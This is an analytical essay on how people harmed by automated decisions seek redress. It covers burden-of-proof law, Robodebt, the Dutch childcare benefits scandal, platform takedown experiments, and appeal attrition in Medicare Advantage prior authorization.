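With a nine-to-one split, the minimum is 10%. With a unanimous vote it is zero, but the decision can still be wrong, because ten models trained on the same data can share a mistake. The calculation also assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. With only ten models, the estimate is rough.

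The vote does not show which side is right, so it supports a fresh review by a person more than automatic approval. But it is hard to argue that the evidence requires a refusal when four of ten equally good models would approve the applicant. She cannot produce this figure herself because only the lender can train the other models, so it will exist only if somebody requires the lender to produce and report it. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and argue that an organisation unable to support a real challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

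They also think Europeans may already have a right to such evidence under Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets people contest decisions that a machine makes alone. That is an argument about how courts should read the article. Stewart thinks current practice produces only explanations, which is also all that Article 86 of the AI Act promises.

### Getting a court to listen

In the United States, a claimant can fail before a court considers the evidence. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, identifies three obstacles: companies document little about their systems, claimants struggle to establish standing, and judges may exclude claimants' experts.

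Standing is the right to have a court hear a case. In federal court, the claimant has to show an injury, a link between the injury and what the defendant did, and a remedy that the court could order. The injury must be "concrete and particularized" and must have happened or be about to happen. Under Supreme Court decisions from 2013 and 2016, fear of harm or a breach of procedure alone is not enough. A person whose file contains an error that no lender has yet relied on may therefore have to wait until a lender denies her a loan because of it. The man can show standing more easily because he has lost money and can name the decision that caused the loss.

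Expert evidence adds a cost that few individuals can pay. Judges decide whether an expert may testify by considering whether others have tested and reviewed the expert's method, how often it errs, and whether specialists generally accept it. Methods for auditing algorithms are new, and specialists still disagree about them. The company also holds the system the expert would need to examine.

In *Newman v. Google*, Black video makers claimed that YouTube had restricted their work because of their race. They could not see inside the filtering system, so they relied partly on Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had complained about biased filtering. The court rejected this evidence and found too little to show intentional discrimination. Metcalf and colleagues argue that missing documents made the claim almost impossible to bring, whatever its merits.

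### Moving the burden by law

Legislators can lighten the claimant's burden of proof without removing it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, does this for products put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new law covers software, and a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

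The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company can ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential, but it cannot use them as a blanket reason to refuse. If it does not disclose what the court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the sort of damage she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When a defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes, the court presumes the link as well.

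Another rule is especially relevant to AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is *likely*. Under the preamble to the European Union's adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The company can rebut every presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that AI companies will probably use often.

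The Directive also eases the burden of finding out what went wrong and who is responsible. A claimant who does not know who made a product can ask the distributor, which becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. The three-year limit for suing starts only when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

These rules would spare claimants a great deal of work, but they cover only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The loan applicant and the man with the mismatched earnings lost only money, so they have no claim under the Directive. It is also unlikely to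 help Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT called a murderer, because it does not cover damage to reputation and its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

The woman in the deepfake has a better chance if the image has made her ill. She could sue the maker of the image tool, and the maker could not reduce its liability by blaming the man who typed the prompt. She might also argue that a tool that breaks the AI Act's new ban on generating such images is presumed defective, although courts would have to decide whether that ban counts as a product safety rule. But if the man used free, open-source software developed outside any business, the Directive would not apply.

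In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped some of the others. It covered claims based on fault, where the claimant has to show that somebody acted wrongly and so caused the harm. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have lowered the evidence that claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions. The Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission would consider a new proposal or another approach.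 People with financial losses therefore depend on national law, where the ordinary burden of proof often applies in full.

Discrimination law has an older way of shifting the burden of proof. In American employment cases, a claimant can show that a hiring practice excludes one group much more than others, and the employer then has to justify the practice as necessary for the job. Johari (2026), in *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems*, proposes adapting this approach to algorithms, with disclosure rules that protect trade secrets. It suits systems whose workings are hidden, because a claimant can often see an unequal outcome without knowing its cause. Canada's Supreme Court imposed a similar requirement on a public body in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), holding that the prison service could not rely on risk tools for Indigenous prisoners without checking that the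 tools worked for them.

This route has worked for a refused borrower. *Naming something collective does not make it so* (Hakkarainen, 2021) describes a case in which a Finnish tribunal found unlawful discrimination because a lender's software had scored a man on a combination of features that included his gender, age and place of residence. But a claimant needs a comparison with other people, and one applicant sees only her own refusal. The features that counted against her may also not match a category the law protects. Hakkarainen therefore argues for collective protection, including oversight before anybody is harmed, so that no single claimant has to gather the evidence of a pattern.

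A person harmed by a simple mistake may have no pattern to show. Johari describes how, in the Indian state of Telangana, software that matched records across databases led to the cancellation of 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. Research on such systems finds that false matches mostly affect people with common names, inconsistent spellings or incomplete records, who are often the least able to correct them. They have to prove that the data describe someone else, and the documents they need may contain the same misspelling.

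## How organisations move costs onto claimants

An organisation shifts the burden onto claimants when it makes them do work it could have done itself. In Telangana, families whose food cards had been cancelled had to show that a database had confused them with other people, which the state could have checked before cancelling the cards. Asking claimants for information that only they have does not shift the burden. A platform can ask a woman shown in a deepfake whether she consented to it, because only she knows, but it shifts the burden if it makes her search its own servers for further copies.

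Burden shifting usually comes down to five choices about the process:

- Who searches for errors. An agency can check a mismatch against its own records before it writes to anyone, or it can send the letter and leave the recipient to find the mistake.
- Who must act first. The organisation can wait until it has made its case, or it can treat its decision as final unless the claimant objects.
- What happens by default while a claim is open. An agency can keep paying a benefit or stop it, and a platform can hide a reported image or leave it up.
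- Who must repeat. The organisation can apply one correction to everybody with the same problem, or it can make each person win the same argument again.
- Who pays for delay. If a slow answer costs the organisation nothing, the claimant bears the whole cost of waiting.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's federal government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used simple automated averaging and involved no machine learning. The government already had a process for matching tax office records with those of Centrelink, the welfare agency. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes Robodebt as little more than that process with the human investigators removed.

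The Robodebt software took the income that the tax office had recorded for a person over a period, spread it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink at the time. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court ruling that approved the victims' latest compensation, describes this method.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office has $13,000 on record for the year. Software that averages this over 26 fortnights gets $500 for each, so she appears to have failed to report $500 in every fortnight she was on the benefit. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, the software will calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600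 in total, even though she owes nothing.

The Commonwealth then asked the recipient to explain the difference. She needed payslips or bank statements to show when she had worked, and if she did not send enough information, the Commonwealth decided that she owed the money. Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average cannot prove. Carney says the scheme reversed the onus of proof, since recipients had to disprove debts that the state had never established. The departments already held data showing that many recipients did not have steady incomes, so they could have known that the averages would often be wrong.

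The Commonwealth collected the supposed debts by default. It deducted them from later benefits, intercepted tax refunds, took money from bank accounts and used private debt collectors. Officials had previously calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while the automated scheme produced about 20,000 a week. Each debt cost the agency very little to raise but could take the recipient days to disprove.

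Beach puts Robodebt's unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, asserted against about 433,000 people. The Commonwealth collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. Carney, using figures from a later public inquiry, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. By either count, Robodebt is one of the largest known cases of harm from automated decisions.

A win at the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions did not help other recipients. The tribunal rejected income averaging many times, but the Commonwealth kept using it. According to Carney, the Commonwealth avoided publicity by not appealing when it lost at the tribunal's first level. Each new recipient therefore had to discover the flaw and argue the case from the beginning, and only about one wrong debt in 2,000 reached external review. The scheme ended after a Federal Court order in November 2019 found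 one recipient's debt unlawful.

### What Robodebt's victims had to do to be paid

The Commonwealth promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a further $112 million, including legal costs, to settle a class action. Refunds were already under way, so the remaining claims were mostly for interest, and the settlement largely compensated people for the delay. About 394,000 people shared the money without having to register, and they received less than $300 each on average.

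A second settlement followed because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, uncovered thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The Commonwealth agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million for compensation, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

This time victims had to register with Gordon Legal, the law firm that had brought the case, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave them until 6 March 2026 to do so. Anyone who did nothing would receive no money and would lose the right to sue over the same claims. The court later admitted people who had registered by 15 May. Those who registered had a choice of routes, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the expected payment dates as of October 2026.

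| Route | What the claimant must show | Amount | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment for people who had paid money they did not owe | Nothing after registering | $1,750 | October 2026 to March 2027 |
| Fixed payment for people who had paid nothing, or no more than they really owed | That the false debt caused some other loss | $1,000 | October 2026 to March 2027 |
| Individual assessment | Each loss, with evidence, including a doctor's for psychiatric illness | Up to $20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and up to $50,000 for illness, with no cap on aggravated damages | From mid-2028 |

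A person who paid a false debt in 2016 may wait 12 years for compensation for the illness it caused. The scheme charges claimants nothing, but the notice warned them that gathering evidence might cost them money.

Beach counted about 116,000 registrations, while Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reported about 125,000. Even the higher figure is under 30% of the 433,000 people who faced an unlawful debt. Some of the others may have thought $1,750 was not worth the effort or may have wanted nothing more to do with the matter. One objector told the court that many victims were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register, particularly as the first settlement had not required it.

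Registration can be defended. After payments to the litigation funder, the lead claimants and others, about $440 million remained for the victims. Paying $1,750 to each of the roughly 394,000 people entitled to the higher fixed payment would have cost about $690 million. Dividing the fund equally among them would have given each about $1,100 without a form, but left nothing extra for people whose debts had made them ill. Registration directed more money to those who asked for it, and perhaps to those who had suffered most, though the people Robodebt harmed most may also have been the least able to ask.

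Two other terms are harder to defend. Any money left in the fund goes back to the Commonwealth, so the party that caused the harm gains if victims do not claim, although Gordon Legal, not the Commonwealth, decides the claims. The settlement also pays nothing to people who answered a Robodebt letter with their real income records and never had an averaged debt. Some of them did owe money, but they had spent their own time doing the agency's checking for it.

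Another objector said the evidence rules were too demanding, because people in severe hardship could not afford a doctor at the time and had no means of keeping records. Beach approved the scheme as fair overall, and the $1,750 payment avoids this problem for most people who had paid. But a victim claiming for serious psychiatric harm still has to document an illness that may have begun up to ten years earlier.

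### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a risk model to help select parents for investigation. Unlike Robodebt, this model learned from past cases, and it also treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk, as Pi and colleagues describe. Between 2013 and 2019, the authority wrongly demanded that parents repay the benefit.

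Officials used the model only to choose whom to examine, and much of the damage came from what they did next. They could stop the benefit while they investigated, and parents had to document their childcare costs and show that they had paid their own share. The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid amount, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. For years the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent who appealed could prove that she had paid nearly everything and still lose. The authority also refused repayment plans to parents it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

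The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of families. An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, and Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. Carney, citing research by Maarten Bouwmeester, argues that legal and political checks on automated welfare systems failed partly because redress procedures were complicated and legal aid was lacking. Parents who needed the benefit to afford childcare were unlikely to be able to pay a lawyer.

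The government offered recognised victims a flat €30,000. This required much less work from parents than an itemised claim, since they did not have to prove the value of each loss. But parents had to apply to be recognised, and those who had lost more than €30,000 faced a fuller assessment and then a separate claim for their actual damage. Many waited years. The compensation scheme thus kept part of the original design, as parents again had to document their finances for officials. Some of this was unavoidable, because people who lost more are owed more, and officials need evidence to determine how much each person lost.

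### What a deterred claim is worth

Either government could profit when people gave up, even if it did not want them to. Suppose a software error causes a company to wrongly charge some of its customers. There are 1,000 possible claims, half of them valid. Each claim costs $50 to handle, and the company owes $400 on each valid one. It can offer a simple form, or it can require several documents and a phone call during office hours, which deters 600 people, half of them with valid claims.

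| | Simple process | Difficult process |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost of handling, at $50 each | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Paid on valid claims, at $400 each | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Total cost to the company | $250,000 | $100,000 |

The difficult process saves the company $150,000. Of this, $30,000 is a real saving on staff time and $120,000 is money it owes 300 people. If the simple form takes an hour and the difficult process takes six, the 400 people who persist spend a total of 2,400 hours instead of 400. Those hours do not appear in any accounts because the company does not pay for them.

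Deterring an invalid claim saves the company $50, while deterring a valid one saves $450. Friction that kept away all 500 invalid claims and no valid ones would save only $25,000. The company therefore gains most from the friction that does the most harm, and a manager who sees only that the cost of complaints has fallen by 60% cannot tell whether the friction deterred valid or invalid claims. Rewarding managers for cutting that cost is enough to produce harmful friction, even if nobody lies or gives an improper order.

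Angry customers, journalists and regulators can make this less profitable. But if the company has only a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 million to cancel the expected gain. If it only had to pay the 300 people what it already owed them, it would be no worse off than if it had been honest from the start.

Robodebt's figures support this. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. Reports often put the eventual cost at $2.4 billion, but most of that is cancelled or refunded debts that nobody had owed. The Commonwealth paid at most about $660 million in the two settlements, on top of returning other people's money. It paid the settlements only because a class action and a Royal Commission both succeeded.

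A takedown request differs from the example because the platform usually owes the woman in the deepfake no money. Ignoring her saves only the cost of the review, perhaps a few dollars, but unless a law imposes a penalty, the platform has no financial reason to respond.

### Two ways to report the same image

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the law matters in an experiment on X. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, they used AI to create nude images of five invented women, and checked with facial recognition and image searches that the faces matched no real person. They posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. Then, through accounts in the women's names, they reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They made the two messages as similar as they could. One began by stating that the sender owned the copyright to the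 photo, and the other that the photo was of her. Both said that she did not consent and asked X to remove it immediately.

X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the images in the other group during the three weeks the researchers watched. It temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted the copyright group's images but took no action against the five that posted the other group's, although its policy required it to permanently suspend people who originally post such material.

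Copyright reports have legal force because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. In 2024 no federal law required the same for intimate images, so X could ignore its own policy at no legal risk. X removed nude images within a day when they were reported for copyright infringement, so its failure to remove those reported under its own policy was not a technical problem. The reporters' credibility is also an unlikely explanation, because the copyright reports came from equally new and empty accounts.

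The experiment was limited to one platform and five different images, all of young white women. X handled the copyright reports in batches, so the 25 removals were not 25 independent decisions. The posts averaged about eight views each, and a platform might act faster on a popular post. Different teams, with different staffing, may also handle the two forms. But a company's decision to staff one team better is itself a response to legal pressure, so a difference in staffing would do little to weaken the conclusion.

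Even when copyright reports worked, they were no solution for most victims. The person who takes a photo normally owns the copyright, so a woman whose former partner photographed her, or whose face somebody put on another body, may have no claim. The form required a name, a home address and a job, and X passed the report on to the person who had posted the image, so a victim of a violent man would have sent him her address. The researchers first tried a short message, which failed, and X asked for more information. In an earlier test, they also found that reporting one copy of an image did not lead X to remove an identical copy, even from the same account. Claimants had to find and report the other copies themselves, although X knew which image it had just deleted.

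Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has set a legal deadline for platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images. Repeating the experiment would directly test whether X ignored the reports because no law required it to act, but nobody has published a repeat yet.

### Years of resistance

An organisation can also shift costs onto claimants by prolonging a dispute. Pi and colleagues observe that when organisations deny or play down a harm, they force claimants to spend time and money proving it, even if the denial eventually fails. Their 43 cases, chosen for variety and not to be representative, include several clear examples.

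Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a reduced fare. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered compensation in 2024, but Moffatt had to bring a legal case to get a fare adjustment. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home care hours of nearly half the people it assessed under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When some of them sued, the state argued that they must first complete its internal appeals, but its supreme court disagreed. The state restored care to individual claimants while resisting an audit of the algorithm, which left everyone else to bring their own challenge.

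In 2012 claimants in Idaho sued over the formula that set their Medicaid budgets, and the state called the formula a trade secret. They changed their argument, saying they could not fairly contest a cut without seeing its basis, and in 2017 won a settlement that required a new formula and better appeal rights. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for failing to carry out the settlement. The work was still incomplete in 2026, 14 years after the lawsuit began.

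Pi and colleagues record that 13 of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, 14 took between one and eight years, and 16 were still open. The coding is rough. For example, they list a lawsuit over wages at McDonald's as ending within a year but describe it as continuing in the accompanying summary. The people complaining lost some of the disputes that ended quickly.

The quick successes had features in common. In 2020, for example, the British government used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the school-leaving results that decide university places, and abandoned it within days of issuing the grades. The harm was obvious, the students knew whom to blame, and the government could use teachers' grades instead. By contrast, the five cases about cash benefits or Medicaid, in the Netherlands, Jordan, Arkansas, Idaho and Missouri, each lasted at least five years. Five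 cases prove little, but disputes plausibly last longer where the claimants are poor and the organisation saves money for as long as it resists.

The man whose benefit claim failed over mismatched earnings has rent to pay and is unlikely to wait 14 years for a ruling. He will probably find other work, borrow money or drop the appeal long before then. An agency that can wait longer has an advantage over him, whatever the merits of its case.

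### Does it matter whether anybody meant it?

Carney notes that a burden may be deliberate or accidental. Robodebt is an unusually good test of whether accountability should depend on that difference, because two judges considered the same scheme five years apart.

In 2021 Justice Murphy called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration, but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". The Royal Commission later published documents showing that lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that income averaging might conflict with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 passed on the department's advice that the scheme needed new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that no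 legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

On this evidence the victims added a claim for misfeasance in public office. To win, they would have had to prove that officials acted beyond their powers, knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it, knew of or disregarded the likely harm, and caused that harm. Beach thought this was generally difficult to prove, but considered the case against the Commonwealth stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems had become well known. The parties settled without any admission of liability, so no court decided the point.

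The Robodebt documents suggest that officials knew the debts might be unlawful, but even these documents do not show that anybody designed the letters so that people would fail to answer them. If accountability had depended on proof of a plan to wear people down, the victims would probably have received nothing.

The victims did not have to prove what officials knew or intended to get their refunds, because the Commonwealth had no legal basis for the debts and had to return the money. The extra compensation did depend on what officials knew. It came five years after the first settlement, and only because an inquiry had obtained documents that the victims could not. Making redress depend on intent therefore shifts the burden onto claimants, since the organisation holds the evidence of its own motives.

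Intent should still matter in punishment. It would be unfair to treat an official who misread a rule like one who hid legal advice, and if organisations faced heavy penalties for every honest mistake, some would stop offering useful services or hide their errors. States have not always drawn the same distinction for the people they accuse. The Royal Commission found that Australian ministers often mentioned innocent reporting errors and welfare fraud together, and the Dutch authority denied parents repayment plans because of a label about their intent.

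In many cases, an organisation does not wish to harm claimants but keeps a process after learning that it does. Britain's Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, counts wages by the date a person receives them, so payments can swing sharply for people whose paydays do not match the benefit's monthly periods. According to Carney, the government accepted the argument that rebuilding the system would cost too much, which left claimants to cope with the uneven payments. Australian officials made a similar choice when they continued Robodebt for almost three years after its faults became plain.

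Later Australian practice was better. In 2024 a tribunal found that the welfare department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the department suspended recovery of the debts affected by the ruling. Claimants therefore got relief before anyone had established who was at fault. The man with the mismatched earnings should get similar relief. His agency should stop relying on the disputed record, correct it, and pay him what it owes with interest, without making him find out what the officials who bought the software were thinking.

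## Who gives up, and who gets help

If the man with the mismatched earnings drops his appeal, the agency's records will show a refusal that nobody disputed. Attrition is the loss of people with valid claims, like his, at each step between the harm and the remedy. Organisations rarely see it because they count only the claims that reach them. The reversal rate, the share of appeals that change the original decision, also leaves these people out, so a high rate can make a process look much better than it is.

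### The errors nobody appeals

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Of the people it wronged, 100 appeal and 80 win. For simplicity, assume nobody appeals a correct decision. This leaves 920 errors uncorrected, 900 because nobody appealed and 20 because the appeal failed. Yet the agency could present its 80% reversal rate as proof that its appeals work.

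A critic could misuse the same figure by claiming that the agency gets 80% of its decisions wrong, when it gets 10% wrong. People choose whether to appeal, so those who do are not a random sample, and their success rate is weak evidence about everyone else's cases.

A better process can have a lower reversal rate. If the agency simplified its form and 600 of the wronged people appealed, some with weaker evidence, perhaps 420 would win. The reversal rate would fall to 70%, and uncorrected errors would fall from 920 to 580.

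Ordinary hurdles are enough to lose 900 people out of 1,000. The steps below, also invented, correspond to the learning, compliance and psychological costs and the burden of proof.

| Step | People who complete it | Share of those who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect that the decision is wrong | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Find out how to appeal | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Collect the evidence | 150 of 300 | 50% |
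| Send the appeal despite the stress | 100 of 150 | 67% |
| Win | 80 of 100 | 80% |

Each step keeps at least half the people who reach it, so a manager responsible for only one step would not see a disaster. Because the losses compound, fixing a single step would still leave most errors uncorrected. A refusal letter so clear that everyone spotted the mistake would double appeals to 200 and wins to 160, but 840 errors would remain. To correct half the errors without changing the success rate, the agency would have to keep about 89% of people at each of the four steps before the ruling.

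### Medicare Advantage

American health insurance provides real figures on refusals and appeals. Nearly all members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, need prior authorization for some treatments, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, has the newest full counts. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, and it leaves about 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

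The pattern is stronger for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions on admission in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that the insurers refused 12% of requests, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

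| For every 1,000 refusals | All requests, 2024 | Nursing facility admission, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 115 | 180 |
| Reversed on appeal | 93 | 171 |
| Upheld on appeal | 22 | 9 |
| Never appealed | 885 | 820 |

Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong. If they were wrong at the rate at which insurers reversed appealed refusals, about 2.9 million errors would remain. That is probably too high, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some of those who didn't appeal will have received another treatment. At a tenth of that rate, about 290,000 errors would remain. If more than roughly one in ten unappealed refusals was wrong, insurers left more errors uncorrected than they corrected.

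A reversal does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked necessary documents that the appeal then supplied, though the patient still had to wait. HHS OIG was more critical of a 95% reversal rate. It concluded that insurers had initially refused some people medically necessary care, and it worried about the refusals that nobody had challenged. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. Those variations may justify checking requests carefully, but they do not explain why insurers reversed nearly every refusal they had to reconsider.

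Reversal rates are also a poor guide to where patients are worst off. Insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. They reversed only 36% of those refusals on appeal, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The rates alone don't show whether the refusals were sounder than those for nursing facilities or the reviewers were more stubborn.

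Since 2026 a federal rule has required insurers to publish their own figures, including the share of refusals they reverse on appeal, but only as percentages. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures from the largest insurers. In Medicare Advantage they refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The 67% can't be compared directly with the previous year's 80.7%, because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by membership.

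Without the number of appeals, a reader cannot work out attrition. The agency in the invented example could publish its 80% figure without disclosing that only 100 people had appealed. If an insurer reports reversing 0% of refusals on appeal, a reader cannot tell whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

### What is known about algorithmic refusals

None of these public counts separates decisions made with AI from the rest. Insurers report how many requests they decided and approved, how many people appealed, and how those appeals ended, but they do not have to record whether software assessed the request. In 2026 the federal Medicare agency began a pilot to collect figures by plan and type of service, which it expects to extend to all plans in 2027. The inspector general wants the agency to record the contractor as well. That would help, but a contractor's name would not identify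 the tool its staff used.

One contractor, naviHealth, is a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose software, nH Predict, is at the centre of several lawsuits. HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facility admission and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures cover decisions to admit a patient, so they should not be treated as results of nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparison with about six million earlier patients.

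Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the industry, traces the case. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, that only about 0.2% appealed, and that the company knew this.

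Potter explains that the software's widely repeated 90% error rate comes from the complaint and covers only refusals that patients challenged. By the complaint's numbers, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 refusals and won 18, so we can infer almost nothing about whether the other 9,980 were correct. This 0.2% appeal rate is also far below the 11.5% and 18% in the federal data. The complaint may cover different decisions, or its figure may be too low, and there is no public count of nH Predict cases to check it against. A parallel suit against Humana, which also used naviHealth, makes the same allegations about appeals, according to JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights*.

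UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the courts have not yet ruled on that. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the surviving claims rest on the company's promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. The court ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019.

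The software may determine the result even if staff make every decision. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, with staff at risk of discipline for missing it. A patient who appealed would then be disputing a prediction that her doctor had little power to change.

Neither suit is close to giving patients an answer. The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 2026 to submit expert evidence on whether the case can proceed for everyone affected. A judge let the Humana case go ahead in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead*, 2025), but in May 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that they needed more time to submit such evidence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

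Better evidence may come from six states where, since January 2026, the government has been testing AI and similar tools for prior authorization of selected services in traditional Medicare, the publicly run version of the program. If officials publish the test's appeal figures separately, outsiders will be able to see how many people challenge refusals that AI helped produce. Comparisons with earlier years will be rough because the last comparable figures are from 2022, when people appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals.

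### Do appeals favour people with means?

The usual remedy for a bad automated decision is a right to human review. The Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that this right can widen inequality. People with more money, time and confidence in dealing with officials are likely to appeal more often, so the remaining errors will fall mostly on those who have less.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 wronged people in the earlier example are well off and 500 are poor. Of the 100 who appeal, 80 are well off and 20 are poor, and each group wins 80% of its appeals. The software wronged the same number of people in each group, but the appeals leave 436 uncorrected errors among the well-off and 484 among the poor.

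Still, no one in this example is worse off than they would have been without appeals, and 80 people are better off. This kind of inequality does the most harm when the thing at stake is scarce. The essay's main example is the exam grades that algorithms assigned during the pandemic. If wealthy families win higher grades on appeal, including some that were not deserved, their children may take university places from others. A patient who gets an insurer to reverse a refusal of nursing care does not take a bed from the next patient as directly. For benefits and insurance, the inequality is a reason to help more people appeal, but only a weak reason to abolish appeals.

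The essay adds that human review often makes decisions less accurate, citing research that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954. It describes MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 claims that the algorithm marked as fraudulent were not. When officials worked with the system, about 44% of their fraud findings were false, which the essay considers little better than tossing a coin. But that means 440 of every 1,000 people accused were wrongly accused instead of 850, a difference that would matter to most of them.

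The research that began with Meehl mainly compares people and formulas making predictions, whereas an appeal can add evidence that the formula never had. If the man sends payslips showing that one of his earnings records belongs to someone else, the official can spot the error without having better judgement than the software.

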